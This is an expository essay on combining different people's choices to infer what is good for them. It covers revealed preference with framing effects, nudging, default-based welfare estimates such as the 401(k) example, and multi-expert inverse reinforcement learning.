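# Combining different people's choices to infer what is good for them: identical preferences, representative samples and what happens without them

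## Why the choices of different people are combined

Pooling means treating choices made by different people as one data set in order to learn what is good for them. Economists pool the decisions of employees, shoppers and survey respondents when they evaluate a policy. AI developers pool people's comparisons of pairs of answers when they train a model to produce answers people prefer. In both fields, each person usually supplies only one or a handful of choices, which is not enough to work out what that person wants. Adding other people's choices helps only under some assumption about how the people resemble one another, and what one can conclude depends on that assumption.

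Economists traditionally infer preferences from choices. If a person takes an apple when a pear is also on offer, they conclude that the person prefers the apple. This method gives conflicting results when choices vary with something that should not matter. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40 percent of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. Customers control their data under either policy, yet a majority appears to favour privacy under the opt-in policy and sharing under the opt-out policy.

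### Preferences, frames and mistakes

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, set out a way to infer from such choices what is good for the chooser. They consider one person and a finite set of options. The person has a *welfare preference*, a ranking of the options that reflects the person's own good and that nobody can observe directly. An observer sees only the rankings the person displays on various occasions, either by reporting them or by choosing from different menus (sets of available options). These displayed rankings form the *behavioural data set*. A *frame* is a feature of the occasion, such as the default or the order of the options, that can change the choice but does not change what is good for the chooser.

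A *distortion function* D models a person's mistakes. For every possible welfare preference ≻, it gives the set D(≻) of rankings that a person with that preference might display. A welfare preference ≻ is *consistent* with a behavioural data set Λ if every ranking in Λ belongs to D(≻). If a person never makes mistakes, D(≻) contains only ≻, so two different displayed rankings refute the model. If mistakes are possible, the observer keeps every welfare preference that is consistent with the data.

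Rubinstein and Salant illustrate this with a voter who ranks three parties, reporting Left ≻ Centre ≻ Right on one occasion and Centre ≻ Right ≻ Left on another. The observer conjectures that the voter makes only small errors, so that each report swaps at most one pair of neighbouring parties in the true ranking. The only welfare preference consistent with both reports is then Centre ≻ Left ≻ Right, which the voter never reported. Swapping its top two parties gives the first report, and swapping its bottom two gives the second.

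What can be inferred about welfare depends heavily on the conjecture about mistakes. In another example, a person reports c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d and later d ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c. Suppose that a person who mistakenly reverses two options also reverses everything ranked between them. Then the only welfare preferences consistent with both reports are c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d and d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c, so a is better than b even though the person ranked b above a both times.

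In the basic version of the framework, the observer has no record of which frame went with which ranking. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a version in which the observer knows the frame and has a theory of its effect. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) builds on a simplified form of that version, in which each combination of a welfare preference and a frame leads to exactly one displayed ranking. The paper studies nudging, which means choosing a frame that helps people choose better by their own standards without removing any option. To pick such a frame, a regulator first has to learn something about the welfare preference.

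### The limited-search model

One of Benkert and Netzer's two leading examples is a person shopping online. A search engine displays four products, a, b, c and d, on two result pages with two products each. The frame is the pair on the first page. Some products may be out of stock or too expensive, so the menu varies between occasions. The shopper takes the best available product on the first page. If nothing on that page is available, the shopper opens the second page and takes the best available product there.

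Let the welfare preference be c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d and let the first page show {a, b}. The shopper buys a whenever it is available, even if c is available too, which is a mistake. If a is out of stock, the shopper buys b, even if c is available. The shopper reaches the second page only when both a and b are out of stock, and then buys c rather than d. These purchases look like those of someone who ranks the items a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d.

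An observer who has reconstructed this displayed ranking and knows how the shopper searches can infer that a is better than b and that c is better than d, because the shopper chose by the welfare preference within each page. The observer can't infer that a and b are better than c and d, because the page layout alone would put a and b first. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four options, six place a above b and c above d.

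With six candidate rankings left, the observer can't tell which frame is best. The ideal first page would show the two best products, but each of the four products is in the top two of at least one candidate, and none is in the top two of all six. So the observer tries another frame, with {a, d} on the first page. The shopper now displays a ≻ d ≻ c ≻ b, which implies that a is better than d and c is better than b. This observation alone would also leave six candidates, but only four rankings fit both observations.

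| Possible welfare preference | Fits the choices under {a, b} | Fits the choices under {a, d} |
|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d | yes | no |
| c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b | yes | no |
| a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d | yes | yes |
| a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b | yes | yes |
| c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d | yes | yes |
| c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b | yes | yes |
| a ≻ d ≻ c ≻ b | no | yes |
| c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d | no | yes |

In all four remaining rankings, a and c are the two best products. The observer can therefore put {a, c} on the first page and be sure that no other layout is better, without knowing whether a is better than c or b is better than d. Watching the shopper under {a, c} would also show which product is better in each of those two pairs, because every pair of products would then have shared a page once.

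### Satisficing

Benkert and Netzer's other leading example is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. The frame is the order in which the options on the menu are presented. The person is content with either of the two best options, looks through the menu in that order, and takes the first satisfactory one. If the menu contains neither, the person goes back and picks the best one available.

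Suppose the welfare preference is again c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d and the order is alphabetical. The person meets a before c and takes it, so the displayed ranking is a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d. Two welfare preferences could have produced this ranking, the displayed ranking itself and the true one with c on top. Presenting c before a would change the displayed ranking to c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d under either of them. Under every order, the person chooses whichever of a and c comes first, so the observer can never learn from this person's choices which is better. The observer would need to know this to choose the best order.

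A preference is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one candidate. Benkert and Netzer prove that some sufficiently rich data set reveals an optimal frame if and only if the welfare preference is identified. If a person satisfices, the observer cannot find an optimal frame or even rule out any frame as inferior to another. The same holds for a person who faces two options and always takes the default.

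This negative result depends on the assumption that at least two options always pass the person's standard. Rubinstein and Salant let the standard vary from day to day. In their example, the options a, b and c appear in alphabetical order, and on Mondays the person takes c whenever it is available and otherwise a. The person must have passed over a to reach c, so a was not good enough that day and c was. Monday's choices alone then show that the ranking is c ≻ a ≻ b. If the standard is fixed so that two options always pass, such choices never occur, and a thousand satisficers with the same ranking and standard reveal no more than one of them would if observed under every order.

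### Why one person is rarely enough

Benkert and Netzer show that with limited search, two observations, or in some cases three, are always enough to find the best first page, however many products there are. Other models of mistakes can require far more. The general bound for m options is m! − 1 observations, where m! is the number of possible rankings. This is 23 for four options, 119 for five and 719 for six.

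The bound holds because, if the preference is identified at all, the observer can choose the sequence of frames so that each observation eliminates at least one candidate. At most 23 observations therefore reduce 24 candidates to one. Benkert and Netzer also construct a model in which no sequence guarantees a faster result. Each frame in it tests a single candidate, and the displayed ranking either confirms that candidate or eliminates only that one, so the true preference may be the last one left. They devised this model for the proof, so 23 is a worst case, and the model probably does not reflect how people typically err.

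Each of the 23 observations, however, is the whole ranking that a person displays under one frame. An observer could reconstruct a ranking of four options from three choices by offering all four, then the three not chosen, and then the last two. The 23 observations would therefore take 69 choices by the same person under 23 different frames.

Real data are rarely like this. Goldin and Reck point out that researchers typically observe each person under only one frame, as when a new employee joins the pension plan under whatever default the firm has at the time. Experimenters have more control, but *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes how limited time and budgets often mean that each subject answers only some of the questions, with too few repetitions to test subjects individually. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) observe in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* that consumer data usually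 come in aggregate form, so an analyst may not be able to follow individuals at all.

Even a fairly long record of one person's choices can reveal very little once the analyst allows for mistakes. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, applied four well-known models to experimental data with 45 possible comparisons between options. In these models, a person first shortlists some of the menu and then takes the best option on the shortlist. Assuming the subjects chose rationally, their choices revealed the better option in 28 of the 45 comparisons on average, or 63 percent. Under the most informative of the four models, they revealed it in one, or 2 percent. Oddly, a subject whose choices are perfectly consistent reveals nothing under these models, because the shortlist could account for all of them.

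The figure is low partly because of how the models describe shortlisting. When Freer and Nosratabadi added the assumption that the shortlist always contains at least two options, the share rose to about 20 percent. Still, more data from the same person does not always solve the problem. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that several models of imperfect choice allow more than one explanation even when the analyst has the person's choices from every possible menu. Freer and Nosratabadi mention that other researchers, aware of such problems, have proposed using data on whole populations instead.

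Benkert and Netzer similarly suggest in their conclusion that their analysis, which concerns a single person, is also relevant to populations. An observer could combine different people's choices into a single data set if those people have identical preferences, "possibly after controlling for observables", or if they are representative draws from a distribution of preferences. Controlling for observables means comparing or pooling only people who share recorded characteristics such as age, income or occupation. In the shopping example, one person might see {a, b} on the first page and another {a, d}. If both have the same welfare preference and search in the same way, the observer may use the table above as though one shopper had seen both layouts.

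Benkert and Netzer do not develop the remark further. It combines assumptions that lead to rather different results. Two people in a representative sample from a varied population may rank the options differently, and the observer then has no grounds for treating them as one shopper. The sample can still provide information about the population it comes from.

### One ranking, many rankings, and a decision for the group

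One reason to combine different people's choices is to find a single ranking that they all share. This makes sense only if such a ranking exists. If it does, their choices differ only because of frames and mistakes, and each additional person provides more evidence about the same ranking. Rubinstein and Salant compare their framework with social choice theory, which studies how to combine the rankings of a society's members into one. They write that their framework can be applied to societies whose members have a common interest but express it with systematic mistakes. They trace a related idea, with random errors, to Condorcet in 1785.

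A less demanding goal is to estimate the distribution of rankings, which is the share of the population that holds each one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recommends doing this by putting hypothetical choices to a random sample of the population. Goldin and Reck also try to estimate the distribution, starting from the people who choose against the default. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, explain why a policymaker might want similar information. The effect of offering consumers more options depends on how many of them look at all the options, how many look at only some, and how many stick to what they already have. The policymaker can use these shares without knowing which group each consumer belongs to. But the shares are hard to estimate, and *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) criticizes the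 literature for not dealing with the problem of inferring both preferences and departures from rationality from the same choices.

Finally, someone may have to act for a group whose members have different preferences, for example by setting one default for all of them. Even full knowledge of how preferences are distributed across the group can then mislead. In *Which Way to Nudge* (2015), Jacob Goldin criticises earlier work for looking at what the majority of all decision-makers prefer. A default changes only some people's choices, and Goldin argues that their preferences should determine which default is set.

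The people whose decisions a default changes can have very different preferences from the whole group. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reanalyses an experiment in which Serra-Garcia and Szech asked about 600 people whether they would get vaccinated against COVID-19, randomly assigning them to three versions of the question. The share who decided to remain unvaccinated was 34.2 percent when the default was no appointment, 30.3 percent when the default was an existing appointment, and 33.5 percent when there was no default. If the choices made without a default reveal what people want, two thirds of them want the vaccine. But the choice of default changed the decisions of only 3.9 percent, the difference between the first two figures, and about 82 percent of that group preferred to remain unvaccinated. Judged by the people it affected, the better default was therefore no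 appointment.

The numbers are too small to support a policy. With groups of around 200, a gap of 3.9 percentage points is about eight people, and when Benkert and colleagues redrew the two default groups at random 5,000 times, the share from the neutral version lay between the other two in only 2,743 draws. The calculation also leaves out the effects of vaccination on others, as they acknowledge, and it counts everyone equally, whether the wrong default would harm them a great deal or hardly at all. Benkert and Netzer had already warned that finding one frame for people with different preferences is harder than for a single person and may require other criteria of what is optimal. Weighing one person's mistake against another's requires a measure of how much each mistake matters, which a ranking does not provide.

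## Identical preferences: what the assumption buys and how it fails unnoticed

The strongest assumption that justifies pooling is that everyone in the data set has the same welfare preference, so that the rankings ≻₁, ≻₂, …, ≻ₙ of n people are all one ranking ≻. Two people can then choose differently only because they saw different frames or because at least one of them made a mistake. The observer also needs a model of those mistakes, which can be either one distortion function for everyone or a separate one for each person.

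Each person's choices rule out some rankings and leave a list of candidates. If everybody shares one ranking, that ranking is on every person's list, so the observer can keep only the rankings that appear on all the lists. Benkert and Netzer use the same procedure for one person seen under several frames, and it works the same way whether the observations come from one person or many.

In the shopping example, the observer can therefore learn as much from four people who buy one product each as from following one person over time. Suppose they all rank the products c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d. The first shopper sees {a, b} on the first page, with everything in stock, and buys a, so a is better than b. The second sees the same page with both products sold out, turns to the second page and buys c, so c is better than d. The third sees {a, d} and buys a, so a is better than d. The fourth sees {a, d} with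 both sold out and buys c, so c is better than b. The two best products are therefore a and c, and the best first page is {a, c}. In the same way, 69 people could each make one of the 69 choices that a single person would have to make in the worst case for four options.

If all shoppers have the same ranking and search in the same way, the observer doesn't need to know why one saw {a, b} and another {a, d}. The site could show the first page to new customers and the second to returning ones without harming the inference.

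The people do not have to make the same mistakes either. With satisficing, it even helps if they differ. Rubinstein and Salant prove that the choices of a satisficer whose standard varies leave exactly one candidate ranking if and only if, on some occasion, the top two options of the displayed ranking are in the reverse of the order in which the person met them. The result also applies when the choices come from different people instead of different occasions. Suppose three shoppers look through a, b and c in alphabetical order. Two are easily satisfied and always take the first available option. The third is demanding and takes c whenever it is available and otherwise a, which shows that c ≻ a ≻ b. Under identical preferences, this is the ranking of all three. But the observer cannot check this, because the two undemanding shoppers would have made the same choices whatever their ranking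 was.

### Two shoppers with different rankings

Now suppose person 1 ranks the products c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d and sees {a, b} on the first page, while person 2 ranks them a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c and sees {a, d}. The observer knows how both search but wrongly assumes they share one ranking.

Person 1 displays a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, and the observer infers that a is better than b and c is better than d. Person 2 displays a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ c, and the observer infers that a is better than d and b is better than c. The only ranking that fits all four inferences is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, which neither person holds.

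The observer would therefore put {a, b} on the first page. This suits person 2, whose two best products are a and b. Person 1 would keep buying a when c is available, and would buy b instead of c when a is sold out. Benkert and Netzer record a frame's harm as the list of pairs whose order it reverses. For person 1, {a, b} reverses two pairs, and {a, c} would reverse none. With only person 1's choices, the observer would have had six candidates and no grounds for recommending any layout.

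The pooled result also looks more precise than a correct one. When a single shopper with person 1's ranking saw both pages, four candidates remained. Pooling the two people's choices leaves only one, because person 1's true ranking is missing from person 2's list and so drops out of the overlap.

The observer can check only whether some ranking fits all the choices. To see how much this check would catch, keep person 1 as before and let person 2 have any of the 24 possible rankings:

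| What person 2's choices reveal | Rankings person 2 could have | Rankings that fit the pooled data | Recommended first page | Best page for person 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ d and b ≻ c | 6 | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d | {a, b} | no |
| a ≻ d and c ≻ b | 6 | four, all with a and c on top | {a, c} | yes |
| d ≻ a and c ≻ b | 6 | c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b | {c, d} | no |
| d ≻ a and b ≻ c | 6 | none | none | – |

Eighteen of the 24 rankings pass, including person 1's own, so 17 of the 23 rankings that differ from person 1's go undetected. In 12 of these 17 cases the recommended page is wrong for person 1, and in two of the other five it is wrong for person 2. These figures would be probabilities only if all rankings were equally common. If most people have similar tastes, failures are rarer.

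One of the six rankings that fail is d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c. A person with this ranking who sees {a, d} reveals that d is better than a and b is better than c. Combined with person 1's choices, this gives the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a, which no ranking can contain. When one person's choices rule out every ranking, Benkert and Netzer conclude that the model of mistakes is false. With two people, the model may be false or their preferences may differ, and we cannot tell which from the cycle.

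Even this much depends on person 1's ranking. If person 1 preferred a to b but d to c, no ranking by person 2 could produce a cycle. Four people who buy one product each rarely produce a cycle either. Their purchases settle four comparisons (a with b, b with c, c with d and d with a), and only two of the 16 possible combinations of results are cycles.

More shoppers reveal differences more directly, because sooner or later two of them see the same page and the same stock and buy different products. If each preference leads to only one displayed ranking under each frame, one such pair refutes identical preferences. Sometimes choices made under different frames can also refute them. In Goldin and Reck's example of the internet company, 40 percent of customers opt in when sharing their data requires it, and 35 percent opt out when keeping their data private requires it. If the only possible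 mistake is to stay with the default, the first group wants to share and the second does not. *Revealed differences* (Castillo and Freer 2018) presents a test that compares how rational two people's choices look when pooled and when taken separately, but it needs several choices from each person.

### Demonstrators who share a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. If different agents have identical preferences, their combined behaviour can reveal something that no amount of data on one agent under fixed conditions could.

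The agent, whom researchers in this field call an expert, moves between states by taking actions. The reward function r(s, a) is the value to the expert of taking action a in state s, so it represents the welfare preference. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, is the weight of the next period's reward relative to the current one.

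Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts who behave optimally but also attach some value, λ, to varying their actions. Suppose an observer knows the probability π(a | s) with which an expert takes each action in each state. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

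r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

explains the behaviour perfectly, where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Roughly speaking, a higher reward now and a correspondingly lower one in the next period leave the best course of action unchanged. Since v is arbitrary, one unknown number per state remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this holds however rich the data on the expert are.

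A second expert with the same reward can remove the ambiguity. The observer writes the equation for each expert, with a separate v for each. Because the reward is the same, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. With S states and A actions, this gives S × A equations in 2S unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the equations determine the reward, up to a constant, if and only if 2S − 1 of them are independent. The constant stays unknown because adding the same amount to every reward changes no behaviour.

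For this to work, the experts must face different conditions. Rolland and colleagues point out that a single expert would also do if the environment changed over time, the expert adapted to the changes and the reward stayed the same. In one experiment, two simulated experts moved around a grid of 100 squares. One expert moved to a random neighbouring square instead of making the intended move 40 percent of the time, and the other did so 20 percent of the time. The method recovered the reward up to a constant, both in this experiment and when the experts faced the same grid but had different discount factors. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states, there were always 35 independent equations, exactly the number needed.

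No number of experts is enough to determine the reward if part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes independently of everything else, including what the expert does. Rolland and colleagues added wind to the grid and found that the reward remained undetermined. Experts beyond the fourth did not narrow it down further, but all the rewards that still fitted led to the best behaviour under new wind conditions. Similarly, Benkert and Netzer's observer can learn that {a, c} is the best first page without knowing the whole ranking. Another remedy is to assume more about the reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the equations left the reward undetermined until the researchers assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, capital and investment.

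The theorem assumes that the experts share a reward. If they do not, the observer may still find out. On the grid there are 400 equations and only 200 unknowns, so most differences between two rewards would leave the equations without a solution. But some differences would still allow one, and the observer would then infer a reward that explains the first expert's behaviour in the first environment and the second expert's in the second, although neither expert has it. This is the same failure as with the two shoppers, but it is less likely here because the observer knows what each expert would do in every state.

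Real observers have to estimate this from a limited number of actions, so the equations never fit perfectly, and someone has to decide how large a mismatch to attribute to chance. People also make mistakes, and Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that human beings do not follow their idealized model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a method for learning from several imperfect demonstrators.

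### Error or disagreement

Once an analyst allows for errors, disagreement between people no longer rules out identical preferences. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, if one voter who makes only small errors reports both Left ≻ Centre ≻ Right and Centre ≻ Right ≻ Left, the voter's true ranking must be Centre ≻ Left ≻ Right.

That conclusion does not follow if the reports come from two voters who disagree. If both report correctly, one wants the Left to win, the other wants the Centre, and neither ranks the parties Centre ≻ Left ≻ Right. The inference still fails if we allow for small errors. Each report could then come from three different true rankings, and the two voters share a ranking in only one of the nine possible pairs. An observer who assumes identical preferences picks that pair, but the reports give no reason to prefer it. The reports would have refuted the assumption only if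 the second report had been the exact reverse of the first, Right ≻ Centre ≻ Left. Any of the other five possible reports would fit a shared ranking.

Rubinstein and Salant's data set also records which rankings appear but not how often. If 99 people reported Left ≻ Centre ≻ Right and one reported Centre ≻ Right ≻ Left, the conclusion would be the same as if one person had reported each ranking. This is hard to accept for a population, where a report that almost everyone makes should count for more.

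Condorcet assumed that the purpose of voting is to find the best decision for society and that voters sometimes misjudge it (Young, 1988, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*). In the usual version of the model, there is one true ranking, and every voter has the same probability, greater than one half, of comparing any pair of options correctly. If the errors are independent, the most likely true ranking is the one that agrees with the largest number of voters' pairwise comparisons.

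Harvard's *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with 25 voters and four options. Majorities prefer b to a (13 to 12), a to c (15 to 10), a to d (17 to 8), b to c (16 to 9), c to d (18 to 7) and d to b (14 to 11). The last three majorities form a cycle. Condorcet's method still selects a ranking, b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d, because it agrees with 90 of the 150 individual comparisons, more than any other ranking does. The runner-up, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, agrees with 89. If p is 60 percent, the votes are only one and a half times as likely under the first ranking as under the second.

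Young adds that the most likely ranking does not always put the option most likely to be best first. Borda's rule, which counts the comparisons each option wins, sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. In the Harvard example, a wins 44 comparisons and b wins 40. If all 24 rankings are equally likely to begin with and voters are right 60 percent of the time, b is still the option most likely to be best. If voters are right only 52 percent of the time, a is most likely to be best.

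All of this assumes that a true ranking exists. The 13 to 12 split between b and a looks the same whether 12 people chose a by mistake or because they prefer it, and the method returns b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d in either case.

We can reasonably read votes as noisy signals when people are answering a question of fact and want the same thing from the answer, as jurors do when they decide whether the defendant committed the crime. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends this reading for at least some votes on policy, where the question is which proposal would best promote the public good. If 25 people are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. Errors are not independent when a default or a search page misleads many people in the same direction, and asking more people under the same frame does not correct that.

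Identical preferences are also a safe assumption for some consumer choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy markets in which several suppliers offer exactly the same product at different tariffs. Everyone presumably prefers to pay less for a given amount of energy, so a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. But there is little need to pool people's choices here, because an analyst can rank the tariffs by price.

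### Whether there is a preference to share

Infante and colleagues consider the energy market an exception. They argue that in many other cases people may have no welfare preference to discover, let alone a shared one. They call the attempt to reconstruct such preferences *preference purification*, and object that it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions.

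In one experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler randomly assigned students to two groups. One group chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. The other received the mug and then said at which prices they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Already owning the mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and there is no price list to settle the matter, as there is with energy.

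Infante and colleagues also question whether choices that vary with the frame are mistakes. They imagine a man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is more prominently displayed, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows precisely how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. But if nothing determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, SuperReasoner cannot work out which is better and still feels inclined to take the more prominent item. Doing so violates no principle of sound reasoning. If a rational person had to have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and we would learn nothing about what Joe wants from an arbitrary ranking.

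Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the critique and denies that purified preferences require an inner agent. He thinks that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can conclude that he would be better off with the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. Both judgements weigh the same considerations, and Hausman has not explained why the one in front of the mirror is correct. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self does not help if his answer also depends on where he is.

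Hausman's example works if Joe's other attitudes clearly favour one option, as they plausibly sometimes do. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that purified preferences need no inner agent, since they can be the preferences a person ought to have given their underlying desires. But those desires may be too vague to single out one ranking. Thoma describes someone choosing between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near nature. This person favours the first after an annoying commute and the second after seeing pictures of the countryside. Thoma grants that rationality requires them to settle on a stable preference, but it does not follow that one flat is already better for them. Thoma calls this inference the precision fallacy.

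If Thoma is right, two people can have exactly the same desires and still rank the options differently. One can settle on the small flat and the other on the large one without either making a mistake. An observer who sees only the first person's choice and assumes identical preferences would wrongly conclude that the small flat is better for both.

Thoma points out that economists can avoid the fallacy by leaving some comparisons undecided. An incomplete ranking is still enough for some decisions. If all shoppers consider a and c better than b and d but have no settled view on whether a or c is better, the best first page is still {a, c}.

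## Representative draws: learning how preferences are distributed

Pooling can also work when people have different preferences, provided that those who see one frame are comparable to those who see another. Each group is then a sample of how the whole population would choose under that group's frame. The observer uses these samples to work out how many people prefer each option, rather than to find one ranking that fits everyone's choices.

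Goldin and Reck analyse the simplest case, with two options, 0 and 1, and two frames. Frame 0 favours option 0, for example by making it the default, and frame 1 favours option 1. Person i sees only one frame, Dᵢ. Let Yᵢ(0) be the option this person would choose under frame 0, Yᵢ(1) the option they would choose under frame 1, and Bᵢ the option that is better for them. The observer sees either Yᵢ(0) or Yᵢ(1), and never sees Bᵢ.

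Without the subscript, Y(0) is the share of people who choose option 1 under frame 0, and Y(1) is the share who choose it under frame 1. In the internet company example, if option 1 is sharing one's data and frame 1 is the opt-out policy, then Y(0) = 0.40 and Y(1) = 0.65.

### Four assumptions

*Frame separability*, which is part of the definition of a frame, requires Bᵢ to be the same under both frames. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is not a frame, because it changes what the person wants. Rational people can also satisfy this assumption. For example, it holds for a customer who keeps the default because changing it takes effort, as long as the effort does not alter which option the customer would rather end up with.

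*Frame exogeneity* means that the frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose under either frame:

(Yᵢ(0), Yᵢ(1)) ⊥ Dᵢ,

where ⊥ stands for statistical independence. Random assignment guarantees this. It makes the people under each frame a representative sample of the same population, so that any difference between Y(0) and Y(1) is due to the frames.

Under the *consistency principle*, people who would choose the same option under both frames choose what is better for them. Formally, if Yᵢ(0) = Yᵢ(1), then the option chosen is Bᵢ. The traditional approach assumes that everybody chooses what is better for them. Goldin and Reck assume this only of consistent choosers and leave open what the others prefer.

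*Frame monotonicity* means that a frame never causes anyone to switch away from the option it favours, so Yᵢ(1) ≥ Yᵢ(0) for every person. For example, a customer who would opt in to sharing data would not opt out if sharing were the default.

These assumptions are much weaker than the full model of people's mistakes that Benkert and Netzer's regulator needs. The observer does not have to know whether people keep a default because they overlook the alternative, dislike change or want to avoid paperwork.

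### Choosing against the frame

There are four ways in which a person can respond to the two frames:

| Choice under frame 0 | Choice under frame 1 | Kind of person | Share in the privacy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | consistent, prefers option 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | consistent, prefers option 0 | 35% |
| 0 | 1 | follows the frame | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | defies the frame | 0%, by monotonicity |

The shares follow from the people who choose against the frame. Under frame 0, those who follow the frame choose option 0. Anyone who chooses option 1 must therefore be a consistent chooser who prefers it, and Y(0) is the share of such people in the population. Similarly, anyone who chooses option 0 under frame 1 is a consistent chooser who prefers option 0, and their share is 1 − Y(1). Together these two kinds make up all the consistent choosers. The share of consistent choosers who prefer option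 1 is therefore

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)).

In the privacy example, 75 percent of customers (40 + 35) are consistent choosers, and about 53 percent of them (0.40 / 0.75) prefer sharing. The other 25 percent follow the default, so their choices do not show what they prefer.

The 40 percent and the 35 percent come from different customers. Adding them makes sense only because frame exogeneity implies that each group represents the whole population. The customers who chose against the frame are then a representative sample of all consistent choosers as long as the two groups are the same size or the observer uses percentages instead of head counts.

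The 53 percent describes a group and does not show what any particular customer wants. Of every 65 customers who share data under the opt-out policy, 40 want to share and 25 merely follow the default, and the data do not show which group a given customer belongs to. Someone who shares under the opt-in policy does reveal a preference for sharing, but the observer learns this from that customer's own choice and the assumptions about mistakes, not from other customers' choices.

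Observing each person under both frames would show directly who chooses consistently. But Goldin and Reck point out that the order in which people see the frames may influence their choices. Using different people for each frame avoids this problem.

For some purposes, an observer needs only the preferences of consistent choosers. People whose choices vary with the frame may have no underlying preference to discover, as Infante and colleagues think is true of many decisions. Goldin and Reck also mention a referendum in which support depends on the wording of the question. Suppose 50 percent vote yes under one wording and 80 percent under the other, and a proposal needs two thirds to pass. If officials give each wording to a random half of the voters, 65 percent vote yes and the proposal fails. Among voters whom the wording does not affect, 71 percent (0.50 / 0.70) are in favour. The wordings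 still influence the result when mixed evenly, because the voters they affect split equally between the two sides and move the result towards 50 percent.

### A pension plan with two defaults

Goldin and Reck apply the method to data that Madrian and Shea collected at a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join the firm's 401(k) pension plan. From then on, the firm enrolled them automatically, with a contribution of 3 percent of salary, unless they opted out. Under both policies, the firm added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of salary.

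Goldin and Reck compare 4,185 employees hired in the year before the change with 5,702 hired in the year after. In the first group 49.1 percent joined the plan, and in the second 85.9 percent did. Thus 49.1 percent of employees are consistent choosers who prefer to be in the plan, and 14.1 percent are consistent choosers who prefer to stay out. Consistent choosers therefore make up 63.2 percent of the workforce, and 77.7 percent of them prefer enrolment, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

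Head counts would give a different answer. About 2,055 employees joined when they had to sign up, and about 804 opted out when the firm enrolled them. Those who joined make up 72 percent of these employees, which understates support for the plan because more employees could opt out than could opt in.

The employees who follow the default make up 36.8 percent of the workforce. The share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment is therefore between 49.1 percent, if none of these employees prefer it, and 85.9 percent, if all of them do. In general, under the four assumptions, the share of the population that prefers option 1 lies between Y(0) and Y(1). For the internet company, the range is 40 to 65 percent, so the data do not show which option most customers prefer.

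If people who follow the default had the same preferences as those who do not, the 77.7 percent would apply to everyone and the range would narrow to a single number. There is little reason to expect this, because people may follow the default when they have little at stake, and those with little at stake may also tend to prefer a particular option.

Who follows a default also depends on what the default is. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) reports a randomized survey experiment in which Dutch respondents could leave their pension contributions unchanged, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share who chose it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had a similar effect. But the suspension default had the most influence on people with low incomes and high pension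 entitlements, while the doubling default mainly affected patient people, people who do not procrastinate and, above all, impulsive people. A person can therefore choose consistently under one pair of defaults but not another, so the consistent choosers in one study may differ from those in the next.

Goldin and Reck then estimate what the default-followers at the American firm prefer, using further assumptions about how these employees resemble the others. The 77.7 percent figure depends on the original four assumptions but not on the further ones.

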